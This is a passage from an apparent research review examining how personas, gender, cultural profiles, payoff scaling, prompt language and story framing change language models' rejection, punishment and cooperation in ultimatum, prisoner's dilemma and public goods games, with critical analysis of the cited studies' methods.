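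In that model, titles mattered a lot. Male responders accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while female responders accepted $2 from a man only 20% of the time. Pairs of two men and pairs of two women had similar acceptance rates. The difference between the two mixed pairings is highly statistically significant, but the 10,000 pairs are 10,000 wordings of one prompt to one model, so this is evidence that the effect holds across surnames, not across people.

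Aher and colleagues also found that pairs of names with high acceptance rates at $2 tended to have high rates at $3, with correlations above 0.9 among offers from $1 to $4. They see this as support for using names to simulate different individuals. But half of the pairs have mixed titles, and the two kinds of mixed pair hardly overlap in their acceptance rates, so the titles alone could produce much of the correlation. Calculating it separately for each combination of titles would show whether the surnames also affect acceptance.

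### Do men and women behave this way?

Studies of gender effects in humans conflict. Eckel and Grossman (2001), in *Chivalry and Solidarity in Ultimatum Games*, found that people are more likely to accept a given offer if it comes from a woman, which they called chivalry. By contrast, Solnick (2001), in *Gender Differences in the Ultimatum Game*, found that responders of both genders demanded more from female proposers. Li, Qin and Houser (2018), in *Revisiting gender differences in ultimatum bargaining*, repeated Solnick's experiment at a large American university and a large Chinese one and found little evidence of gender differences in either role.

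Aher and colleagues note that their result is consistent with chivalry. Chivalry could explain why simulated men accepted $2 from women, but the rest of the pattern fits Eckel and Grossman's human data poorly. Eckel and Grossman found that women accepted more offers than men, and that pairs of women almost always agreed. In the model's simulations, pairs of women agreed about as often as pairs of men. Given that similarity, the gap between the mixed pairs implies that simulated men accepted $2 more often than simulated women overall, by roughly 20 percentage points. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of the human research, instead reports that men are more likely to reject low offers.

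Gender had far less effect on Gemma-7B. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* tested the model as Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her), with pots of 2 to 10 units. The lowest offer it accepted more than half the time averaged 1.52 units for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. Offers came in whole units, so a gap of 0.06 is far smaller than any change a proposer could make. With no identity in the prompt, the threshold was close to 1, so having any name and pronouns seems to have mattered several times more than which ones the model got. The researchers describe the effects of gender as "modest but significant" stereotypes, but even "modest" seems to overstate the effect on the responder's threshold.

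A name alone may have little effect in GPT-4 too. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) told the model to impersonate "a human called Jerry" and trained a small program on its answers. The program rejected offers below about 20%, which is close to what GPT-4 did without a persona or an emotion in the tests by Mozikov and colleagues. When the prompt added that Jerry "cares a lot about fairness", the trained program rejected offers well below an equal split.

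### Six societies in a system prompt

A culture is a much richer thing to put in a prompt than a title. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, built what they call synthetic cultural agents for six small-scale societies. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most people in behavioral experiments.)

To build an agent for the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, a program searched Google for what characterizes the tribe. The results included Wikipedia, National Geographic and a blog post titled "This East African Tribe's Lifestyle Is Depression-Proof". The program split the text of the top results into chunks and picked out the most relevant ones. GPT-4 then condensed these into a profile covering topics such as lifestyle, economy, kinship and values. The profile went into the system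 prompt of GPT-3.5, along with an instruction to answer like a "representative member" of the tribe.

Each agent then responded 100 times to each offer, from 0 to 100% of $10 in steps of ten percentage points. Human data exist for five of the six societies, from field experiments with stakes of a day or two's wages that Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). The table compares rejections by people and by agents. The agents' figures for low offers are averages of their rejection rates at 10% and 20%.

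| Society | People rejecting offers of 20% or less | Agents rejecting offers of 10–20% | Agents rejecting an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 0 of 8 | 79% | 39% |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 0 of 5 | 75% | 41% |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 1 of 10 | 54% | 43% |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 9 of 21 | 87% | 17% |
| Orma (Kenya) | no such offers | 77% | 46% |
| Yanomami (Brazil and Venezuela) | no data | 95% | 63% |

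The human samples are tiny but big enough to rule out some of the agents' rates. If the Aché really rejected 79% of low offers, the chance of eight acceptances in a row would be about four in a million.

González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their agents reject too much, but argue that the differences between societies resemble the human ones. Of the five societies with field data, the Hadza agents did reject the most low offers, as the real Hadza did. The paper states that the Hadza agents rejected significantly more than the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents, but its table supports this only for the Machiguenga. The Hadza agents didn't differ significantly from the Tsimané agents (p = 0.21), or from the Aché or Orma agents. In the field, the Hadza stand out from all four groups.

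The rejections of equal splits are a bigger problem. Five of the six agents turned down half the money at least 39% of the time, and most rejected at similar rates when offered the entire $10. Henrich and colleagues did find refusals of generous offers among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, but neither group is among the six. In the field, the Hadza mainly rejected low offers.

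A Hadza agent said it refused $6 because getting more than the proposer goes against egalitarian values. That explanation doesn't fit the Hadza agents' other responses, since they accepted 83% of offers of the whole $10.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" to this kind of question. In a separate game, the same agents had $10 of their own and were asked whether they would accept giving some amount of it to another member of the tribe. Across all six societies and every amount from $0 to $10, they agreed less than 3% of the time. They almost always refused whether the question was about keeping all the money, sharing it equally or giving it all away, so their answers don't reflect a coherent view about fairness.

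In González Bonorino and colleagues' benchmark, which used no profile, the model rejected almost every offer of half or less. Adding profiles made it more accepting, so the cultural details in them did not cause the excess rejections. This makes it hard to believe the researchers' suggestion that the high rejection rates might reflect social change. They reason that the online profiles are more recent than the field studies and that these societies now have more contact with markets.

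### A thousand Americans

Kitadai and colleagues had more success with a different kind of persona. They took a survey that had measured 21 behavioral traits in 1,000 Americans, with real money at stake, and gave each participant's results to a separate agent. A typical prompt describes a 50-year-old American woman who got one of three questions right on a reasoning test and scores 0.82 standard deviations above average on "anti-social punishment". Another version kept the age, gender, test score and country but included only six of the traits.

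The researchers measured how far the agents were from people using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much of one distribution you'd have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Model | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

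(The researchers scaled these values, so only the comparisons matter.)

With all 21 traits, GPT-4o's distance from human responders fell by 69% and Claude's by 58%. Gemini did best with six traits and got worse with all 21, perhaps because it applied them too literally and rejected too many offers. The personas generally lowered acceptance of unfair offers, and acceptance rose more gradually with offer size instead of jumping at around 20 coins.

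This is a real improvement, but it's unclear how much comes from the models using the traits correctly. A thousand different prompts will probably make the agents switch from rejecting to accepting at different offers, unlike a thousand identical prompts at temperature 0. That variety smooths the curve even if the numbers in the prompts are meaningless. Randomly shuffling the traits between personas would keep the variety but break up the real combinations. If the shuffled personas matched people just as well, little of the improvement would come from the individual profiles.

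The human responders were also different people from the survey participants. They came from a large collection of classroom experiments. Kitadai and colleagues mention this mismatch as a limitation. Because of it, the study can only compare groups and can't test whether an agent given a particular woman's scores rejects the offers she would reject.

The study provides almost no evidence about demographics. Every agent lived in the US, so country couldn't explain any differences between agents. Age and gender appeared in both kinds of persona, so their effect can't be separated from that of the traits. The full list of traits also includes willingness to punish and dislike of having less than others. A model given those scores doesn't have to infer anything from a person's background, because the prompt nearly states the answer. In this respect, the personas are closer to personality descriptions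 than to names or nationalities.

### Knowledge or stereotype?

When a name or culture in the prompt changes a model's rejection rate, the model may have learned from its training text how groups really differ, what writers believe about them, or both. Training to predict text doesn't separate the two. For example, a novel about a gallant gentleman and a lab report about generous men could both make "accept" more likely after "Mr."

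Aher and colleagues suggest looking for a case where two groups behave the same despite a strong stereotype. If the simulated groups differ anyway, the model is applying the stereotype. Gender in the ultimatum game comes fairly close. The replication in two countries found little difference between men and women, while the model had a 40-point gap between its mixed pairs. This suggests that the model is applying a stereotype, but the older human studies conflict too much to settle the question.

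A model may also show little gender difference because its developers trained it to avoid gender stereotypes. Such a model would treat Joseph and Kelly alike even if men and women really behaved differently, so Gemma's tiny gender gap is weak evidence that it accurately reflects how little gender matters.

The Aché are the most revealing case among the cultural agents. The agents rejected most low offers, but the Aché themselves made generous offers in the experiment and rejected none. According to Henrich and colleagues, the Aché share meat equally among households without any fear of punishment. Hunters often leave their catch at the edge of camp and claim to have found nothing, and others collect it and divide it up. Someone who knew only that the Aché share equally could easily, but wrongly, infer that they punish inequality. Models given fair-minded personas may have made the same inference,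 from valuing equality to punishing inequality, when they rejected more offers than models given kind personas.

The profiles make this sort of error more likely. González Bonorino and colleagues note that outsiders wrote most of the source material, and telling a model to be a representative member of a tribe more or less amounts to requesting a stereotype. People within real groups differ a lot. Among the Hadza, for example, responders in a big camp rejected four of five low offers, while those in smaller camps rejected five of sixteen.

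It is easier to show that a simulation is wrong by comparing it with human data than to show that it is right. A mismatch as big as the Aché's shows that the simulation failed, whatever the cause. A match could come from real knowledge of the group, an accurate stereotype, or memory of the published result. Aher and colleagues tried to guard against memory by inventing new versions of three of their four experiments, but not of the ultimatum game, so their largest model's human-like acceptance curve could come largely from textbooks. The model's gender pattern is less likely to be copied from a single study, since it only partly agrees with Eckel and Grossman's results.

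The cultural agents don't seem to have benefited from GPT-3.5 memorizing the field results. They simulated the Aché very inaccurately, even though those results had been public for two decades when OpenAI trained the model.

The Yanomami are the only group in the study that had no existing ultimatum game results for the model to memorize. González Bonorino and colleagues propose testing the method properly by simulating an unstudied population and then running the experiment in the field. Their Yanomami agents rejected nearly all low offers and 63% of equal splits. Given the results for the other five societies, it would be surprising if real Yanomami did the same.

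## Do the prompt's language and the size of the payoffs change retaliation?

Multiplying every number in a game by ten can change how often a language model cooperates, and so can translating the prompt, although neither should make retaliation more or less worthwhile. There is much less evidence on retaliation itself. In one study, models rejected more ultimatum offers when they bargained in Gujarati or Punjabi than in English. There is hardly any evidence on whether a bigger pot changes which shares models reject.

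### Why a change of units should change nothing

Take a prisoner's dilemma with penalties, where lower numbers are better. Payoff scaling multiplies all of them by the same positive factor:

| What happens to the player | × 0.1 | Original | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Both defect | 0.6 | 6 | 60 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 1 | 10 | 100 |

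Within a single round, defecting is the better move in every column. The force of a threat to retaliate doesn't change either. A player who defects against a cooperating partner saves 2 points in that round. If the partner retaliates and both keep defecting, each later round costs the player 4 points more than mutual cooperation would have. Suppose that the game continues with probability q after each round, and call the scaling factor λ. A threat to defect forever then deters a selfish player if

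2λ ≤ 4λ × q / (1 − q).

The λ cancels, so the threat works whenever q is at least one third, whatever the scale.

This argument assumes that the player cares only about the stated payoffs. An ultimatum responder that gets satisfaction worth 3 tokens from punishing a stingy proposer would reject 2 tokens out of 10 but accept 20 out of 100, because 20 tokens are worth more to it than the punishment. A Fehr-Schmidt responder would treat the two offers alike. The argument also assumes that the player reads 0.2 and 20 equally well, which is less obvious for a language model than for a person.

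### Five models at ten scales

Han, Huynh and colleagues tested this on five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026, accepted by *Interface Focus*). Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, with the penalties above multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, labelled defecting "Option A" and cooperating "Option B", and stated the number of rounds. Each agent also got a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." Across five languages, four persona pairings and ten repetitions of each setup, the models played 10,000 games and made 200,000 decisions.

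The share of cooperative moves varied with the scale in all five models:

| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | Range over all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 40% | 37–45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 65% | 44–68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 68% | 68–87% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 41% | 40–49% |
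| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 87% | 27–91% |

Ten averages will differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how wide a range chance would produce. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a range as wide as the real one, and for Claude only a few did. The effect is real in every model, but it is small in Claude and Qwen and very large in Grok.

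Grok's response is also erratic. Its cooperation fell from 82% at a factor of 0.25 to 63% at 0.5, then climbed back to 81% at 1. It fell again from 88% at a factor of 10 to 65% at 100. No obvious attitude to high stakes would produce this pattern.

GPT and Grok cooperated more as the payoffs grew, while Gemini and Qwen tended to cooperate less. Average cooperation across the five models varies by only 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for a typical single model, so a study that reported only the average would understate the effect of payoff size on individual models.

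At least part of the effect can't be retaliation, because it appears in the first round, before the partner has done anything. Grok's cooperation varied across the payoff scales by 76 points in the first round and by 62 in later rounds. The range was also wider in the first round for Claude, GPT and Gemini, though the first-round range comes from fewer decisions and is therefore noisier.

Han and colleagues can't say why the scale matters. They suggest that the numbers may influence the model more or less relative to the story and persona, which stay the same as the numbers change. They also suggest that models may represent small decimals differently from whole numbers, and much of the change does happen at or below the original scale. A check on Gemini suggests that formatting alone isn't responsible. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by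 about 1 point, while raising the scaling factor from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10.

In some theories of games, the size of the payoffs affects behavior. If players in a population copy whoever is doing better, bigger payoff differences make them more likely to copy the better performer. In the researchers' simulation of such a population, the share of players who always defect rose from 27% at the smallest scale to nearly 100% at the largest. For the language models, the average share of games that most resembled constant defection instead fell from 44% to 28%, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

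### Selfish agents that cooperate more

The personas produced the strangest results in the study. This table gives the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points:

| Model | Factors of 0.01 and 0.1 | Factors of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
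| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest payoff scales, where no penalty is above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish than when it told them to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Averaged over all ten scales, Qwen cooperated 80% of the time as a selfish agent and 7% as a cooperative one. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative, and the persona made no clear difference to GPT.

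The reversal did not appear in a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cooperated far more under the cooperative persona at every scale. Han and colleagues put its results in an appendix because Google had marked that version as a preview, which makes them hard to reproduce.

The researchers think the story is the most likely explanation for Qwen's and Grok's behavior. In a criminal interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect might mean one who cooperates with the police. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini changed their behavior between factors of 0.1 and 0.25, since the story was the same at both.

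Mistaking the penalties for rewards would produce the same reversal. If higher numbers were better, Option B would earn a player 10 instead of 6 when the partner picks A, and 2 instead of 0 when the partner picks B, so a selfish player would always pick B. A cooperative player would pick A, because both players get 6 if they both pick A but only 2 if they both pick B. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options swapped, so the researchers' scoring would record selfishness as cooperation.

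Small decimals might encourage this mistake by looking more like scores than punishments, but this is a guess. Han and colleagues confirmed that the recorded penalties matched the moves, but note that this doesn't test whether the models understood the dilemma. Asking each model which of the four outcomes it would prefer would be an easy way to check.

### Did the partner's last move matter?

The cooperation rates reveal little about retaliation, but the researchers also analyzed how each model moved after each possible outcome of the previous round. Write p(CD) for the chance that a model cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and so on for the other three outcomes. Two scores then separate the influence of the partner's last move from that of the model's own:

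reciprocity = [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)] / 2

persistence = [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)] / 2

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.10 | 0.75 |
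| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Claude was therefore 24 points more likely to defect after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. GPT, Gemini and Grok also responded in kind, but less strongly. Qwen was slightly more likely to cooperate after a defection. These reciprocity scores only measure whether a model moves toward the option its partner just chose, so they would be the same if the model had mixed up penalties and rewards.

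In all five models, the model's own last move predicted its next one better than the partner's last move did. Han and colleagues conclude that the models condition more on their own past actions. Pooling the personas probably exaggerates this effect. If Qwen ignored all previous moves and cooperated at random, 80% of the time with the selfish persona and 7% with the cooperative one, its last move would still help predict its next one, because both depend on the persona. The pooled data would then show a persistence of about 0.54, most of the 0.75 that the researchers measured, without any influence from one round to the next.

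The scores combine all ten payoff scales and all five languages, so they don't show whether larger payoffs make a model more or less retaliatory. Another analysis, which matched each agent's moves to the most similar of four textbook strategies, hints that larger payoffs may increase retaliation in some models. Between the smallest and largest scales, the share of games closest to tit-for-tat rose from 7% to 14% in Gemini and from 12% to 18% in GPT, but barely changed in Claude. However, about 95% of the games labeled tit-for-tat didn't exactly fit any of the four strategies, so the label is weak evidence.

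### The same game in other languages

Language greatly changed how often some models cooperated in these games, but no language consistently produced more cooperation across models. At the original payoff scale, GPT cooperated 86% of the time in English and between 47% and 55% in the other four languages. Claude cooperated most in Chinese (69%) and least in Vietnamese (26%), whereas Grok cooperated 99% of the time in Vietnamese and 54% in Chinese. Language on its own accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in average cooperation, while the particular combination of model and language accounted for another 17%.

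The effect of payoff scale also depended on language. Grok's cooperation varied by 86 points across the scales in English, but by 38 in Chinese. Every model except Claude was most sensitive to scale in English.

An error in the prompts makes these comparisons hard to interpret. The Arabic and Chinese versions list the outcomes as penalties but then tell the model to maximize its reward. A model that took this literally could reasonably treat a penalty of 10 as the best outcome. The researchers knew about the error but kept it to match earlier work, and they avoid attributing the differences to language alone.

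The English, French and Vietnamese prompts don't have this problem, and some models still behaved differently across them. Claude's cooperation rate at the original scale was 44% in English, 37% in French and 26% in Vietnamese. The cause could still be a translator's choice of words rather than the language.

The prompts came from *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a general tool for running such games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) later added payoff scaling to the tool. *FAIRGAME* tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same five languages, and collected 72,000 decisions across the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents generally received lower penalties in English, which suggests more mutual cooperation. Penalties were high in Chinese and Vietnamese,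 particularly for Mistral Large.

The newer data don't support the idea that English generally makes models more cooperative. At the original payoff scale, English was the most cooperative language only for GPT. Total penalties are also a poor measure of retaliation, because two agents that always defect end up with nearly the same total as two that retaliate endlessly after one early defection.

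Buscemi and colleagues also varied the payoffs, but they changed the ratios between them. In their "harsh" version, each player loses 5 points for mutual cooperation and 8 for mutual defection. Defecting against a cooperator saves 5 points, and each later round of mutual defection adds a penalty of only 3 points compared with mutual cooperation. In the "mild" version, defecting saves 2 points and each later round of mutual defection adds 6. All four models defected more in the harsh version than in the mild one. That is a sensible response to different incentives, so it doesn't show that the models respond to scale alone.

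### Rejections in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

The closest thing to a direct test of whether language changes retaliation is an ultimatum experiment in *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The experiment paired each of four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) with each of the others, for 360 games per language. The agents had an English system prompt with instructions to bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. They could haggle before settling, unlike in a standard ultimatum game.

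| Language | Games ending in acceptance | Average first offer (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 |

The differences from English are statistically significant for Punjabi and Gujarati but not for Hindi. Acceptance was again lower in Gujarati and Punjabi in repeat experiments with three other versions of the instruction, including one in the target language.

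The Punjabi result may simply reflect lower offers from the proposers. In Gujarati, first offers were about as generous on average as in English, but the rejection rate rose from 6.9% to 15.6%. Gujarati offers also varied more, so there may have been more very low ones to reject. Sinha and colleagues don't break down acceptance by offer size, so it's unclear whether the extra rejections were of low offers.

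The English games also had no instruction about language. Agents in the other games were told to bargain and "negotiate accordingly", and those words might encourage a model to hold out for more. Telling the English agents to bargain in English would have been a better control.

The models don't seem to have been generally worse at making deals in these languages. In a separate game about agreeing on a price, they reached a deal 99–100% of the time in the three Indian languages and 97% in English. But those figures cover only 308 of the 360 Punjabi games, compared with 350 of the English ones, and some of the missing games could be failed negotiations.

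### Bigger pots and the fear of rejection

Existing experiments with responders provide very little evidence about stakes. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* varied the pot, but Gemma-7B rejected too few offers for the stakes to make much difference, and the researchers report a single threshold for all pots combined. *Sparks of Rationality* also varied the pot, but its analysis is about how emotions changed rejections.

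In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested a much wider range of stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Their ten models played only as proposers, so the study can show how much rejection a model expects but not how much it would reject. The researchers compared each model's ultimatum offers with what it gave in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. A proposer who worries about retaliation should offer more in the ultimatum game.

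Only five models did so fairly consistently. The table gives their average ultimatum offer minus their average dictator gift, in percentage points of the pot:

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 18 | 19 | 15 | −6 |

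(The main text of the paper has GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the model identifiers in its appendix belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.)

The study copies a 2011 Indian experiment in which human responders rejected fewer low offers as the stakes rose. If the models predicted the same behavior, the gap should shrink steadily from left to right. No model clearly shows this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest, but its gap is tiny throughout.

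Some of the swings in the table also have little to do with fear of rejection. The gap between GPT-5's ultimatum offers and its dictator gifts changed mostly because its generosity in the dictator game changed. Its gifts fell from 46% at 20 rupees to 13% at 2,000 and rose again to 47% at 200,000, while its ultimatum offers stayed between 42% and 50% at every stake.

The other five models usually gave more when the other player had no power to refuse, the opposite of what the threat of rejection should produce. GPT-4 gave away nearly half the pot as a dictator but offered between 17% and 32% as an ultimatum proposer. The instructions may partly explain this, because they state that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. A model that follows this advice may offer little even if it would otherwise have expected a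 rejection. The original experiment was designed to elicit low offers in order to study how responders reacted.

The researchers print two examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how to divide 20 rupees. Both weigh people's tendency to reject offers below about 20% against the instructions' recommendation to offer the minimum, and go back and forth at length before settling on 5 rupees. The model's most common offer in the whole experiment was 1 rupee.

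Wording also changed some proposers' offers more than stakes did. Every prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this request at the end, Claude Opus 4.5's average offer rose by about 21 percentage points and Kimi K1.5's by about 30. In their regression, multiplying the stakes by ten thousand lowered Claude Opus 4.5's offers by only about 9 points.

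## Do the story, labels and system prompt around a game change retaliation?

Changing the story around a game can take a language model from never cooperating to nearly always cooperating, even when the rules and payoffs stay the same. Researchers know little about whether this kind of change, called framing, also affects how readily the model retaliates, because almost all the experiments measured cooperation or generosity. The few that involved punishment found effects that were small or had no clear pattern.

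### Punishment under another name

Teo ran one of the few tests that rename the punishment itself. In four versions of the prompt for the public goods game, Teo called the same costly sanction a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. For example, "You may now punish any of them" became "You may now charge any of them". The table shows how many of their 20 tokens the Qwen 2.5 models contributed on average in the last round, first without a punishment stage and then under each label.

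| Model size | No punishment stage | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Of the four labels, "punishment" had the highest contributions in three models and the lowest in the fourth, so the harsh word had no consistent effect. Teo concludes that contributions fell once punishment became possible because of the sanction's cost, not the word for it. The figures don't support this well. With the word "deduction", adding the punishment stage lowered the 14B model's contributions by 2.2 tokens, but switching between labels changed them by as much as 4.8. The label also had a larger effect than the punishment stage in the 7B and 32B models. Teo gives no margins of error for these differences, so some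 may be noise.

Contributions aren't punishment, though, and Teo doesn't report how many points the models assigned under each label, only that the targeting slope (whether high or low contributors receive more punishment) changed substantially between wordings. The label may therefore affect whom the models punish, but not in a predictable way. The program that processed the answers also counted any reply it couldn't interpret as zero points, so if one label produced more of these replies, the models would seem to punish less under that label.

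Like the 1.5B model, the 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more than low ones (slopes of +0.54 and +0.41), while the slope was close to zero at 0.5B and 3B. Teo describes this as a reflex already present in the first round, which fits the 1.5B and 14B models. But the 7B model's first-round slope was −0.54, so it punished low contributors more at first and high contributors more only in later rounds.

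The prompt also weakens Teo's evidence that the models don't retaliate. Teo found that punishment received in one round barely predicted punishment given in the next. But the text for the punishment decision, which Teo prints in full, lists what each player contributed in that round and doesn't mention earlier punishment. A model can't retaliate for punishment that isn't in its prompt, so the correlation should be near zero even if the model would retaliate when given that information.

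Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the whole story of their game, in which players choose between a group whose members can punish each other and a group without punishment. The new version described a "community project initiative" with an "Accountable" group and an "Independent" one. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with punishment 99.6% of the time under the original wording and 100% under the new one. o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, chose it 28.0% of the time under the original wording and 28.6% under the new one.

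The researchers conclude that the story did not significantly alter the core behaviors. That seems right for the choice of group, but o1-mini's share of free riders fell substantially, from 69% to 46%. The comparison also doesn't include how much the players went on to punish each other. A model might join a group that allows punishment without punishing anyone, for example because it expects the others there to contribute more.

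Rejections by responders in the ultimatum game would be a cleaner measure. *Sparks of Rationality* used several versions of the responder's prompt to check whether the wording of the goal mattered, but it averaged the rejections over all the versions, so its results can't show whether the wording had an effect.

### Business meetings and chats between friends

Tests that put the same game into different stories go back to *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024). The paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2 on four games in five social settings: a business meeting, an international summit, an environmental negotiation, a talk between teammates and a chat between friends. Each model made 300 decisions for every combination of game and setting.

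The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight. In Snowdrift, a player does better by defecting if the other player cooperates, and by cooperating if the other player defects. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best move if the other player cooperates. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

The chat between friends consistently produced the most cooperation, but Lorè and Heydari found that the setting mattered more than the game only for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift and cooperated in the other two games, regardless of the setting. The main exception was the chat between friends.

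Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, returned to two of these settings, the business meeting and the chat between friends. They ran no models themselves. They read the cooperation rates off Lorè and Heydari's published charts and turned them back into approximate counts out of 300:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Delight |
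|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% → 32% | 13% → 34% | 17% → 34% | 19% → 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% → 99% | 0% → 99% | 82% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% → 91% | 14% → 93% | 57% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

(The first figure in each cell is for the business meeting, the second for the chat between friends.)

The researchers' main result is that the friendly story raises cooperation by 30.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 29.7 to 31.6. They multiplied every difference by 0.70 as a deliberately cautious stress test, so this figure isn't a direct measurement. Without that step, the average difference in the table is about 44 points. The interval is narrow because it covers only chance variation in the counts, and not errors in reading the charts or the arbitrary choice of 0.70. The average also describes individual models poorly, since GPT-4 reversed its behavior almost completely in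 two games and didn't change at all in a third.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also propose a score for how little a model's choices depend on the story:

R = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. R is 1 if the model makes the same choices equally often in both stories and 0 if its choices don't overlap at all. After the same 30% reduction, GPT-3.5 scored 0.967, LLaMa-2 0.731 and GPT-4 0.651. GPT-3.5 was the most stable by this measure because it rarely cooperated in either story. A model that punished everybody in every story would get a perfect score, so R needs a separate check that the model responds to what other players do.

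The friendship story also differs from the business story in more than its labels, because it says the friends are "aiming for compromise", which gives the model a goal as well as a setting. People also cooperate more when a game sounds like a community venture than when it sounds like Wall Street, but a model that compromises after reading that its character wants to may just be following instructions.

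None of these choices can be retaliation, because each model moves once, before the other player has done anything. The closest is GPT-3.5's defection in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting hurts both players. Lorè and Heydari call this a lapse in rationality at best and spitefulness at worst. Rejecting an ultimatum offer also costs both sides money, but there the responder is reacting to a low offer. GPT-3.5 defected less often in the chat between friends, so a friendly story may reduce unprovoked harm, though it might not have the same effect on a model that a friend has just cheated.

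Framing effects are not always this large. Teo's main experiment, a public goods game with no punishment stage, described the players as participants in a task, as teammates or as rivals. Averaged over all the Qwen models, the description did not significantly change contributions. The competitive version made smaller models contribute more and larger ones less, perhaps because only the larger ones understood it. That version also included an instruction to maximize the model's own earnings, so again more than the story changed.

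### The same persona as a bullet list

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested much newer models on changes that few people would expect to matter. Two copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, 30 times per condition. Both had a persona prompt that describes a player who wants to maximize its long-term payoff, studies the opponent for exploitable patterns and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as two sentences of prose, a bullet list or a small table.

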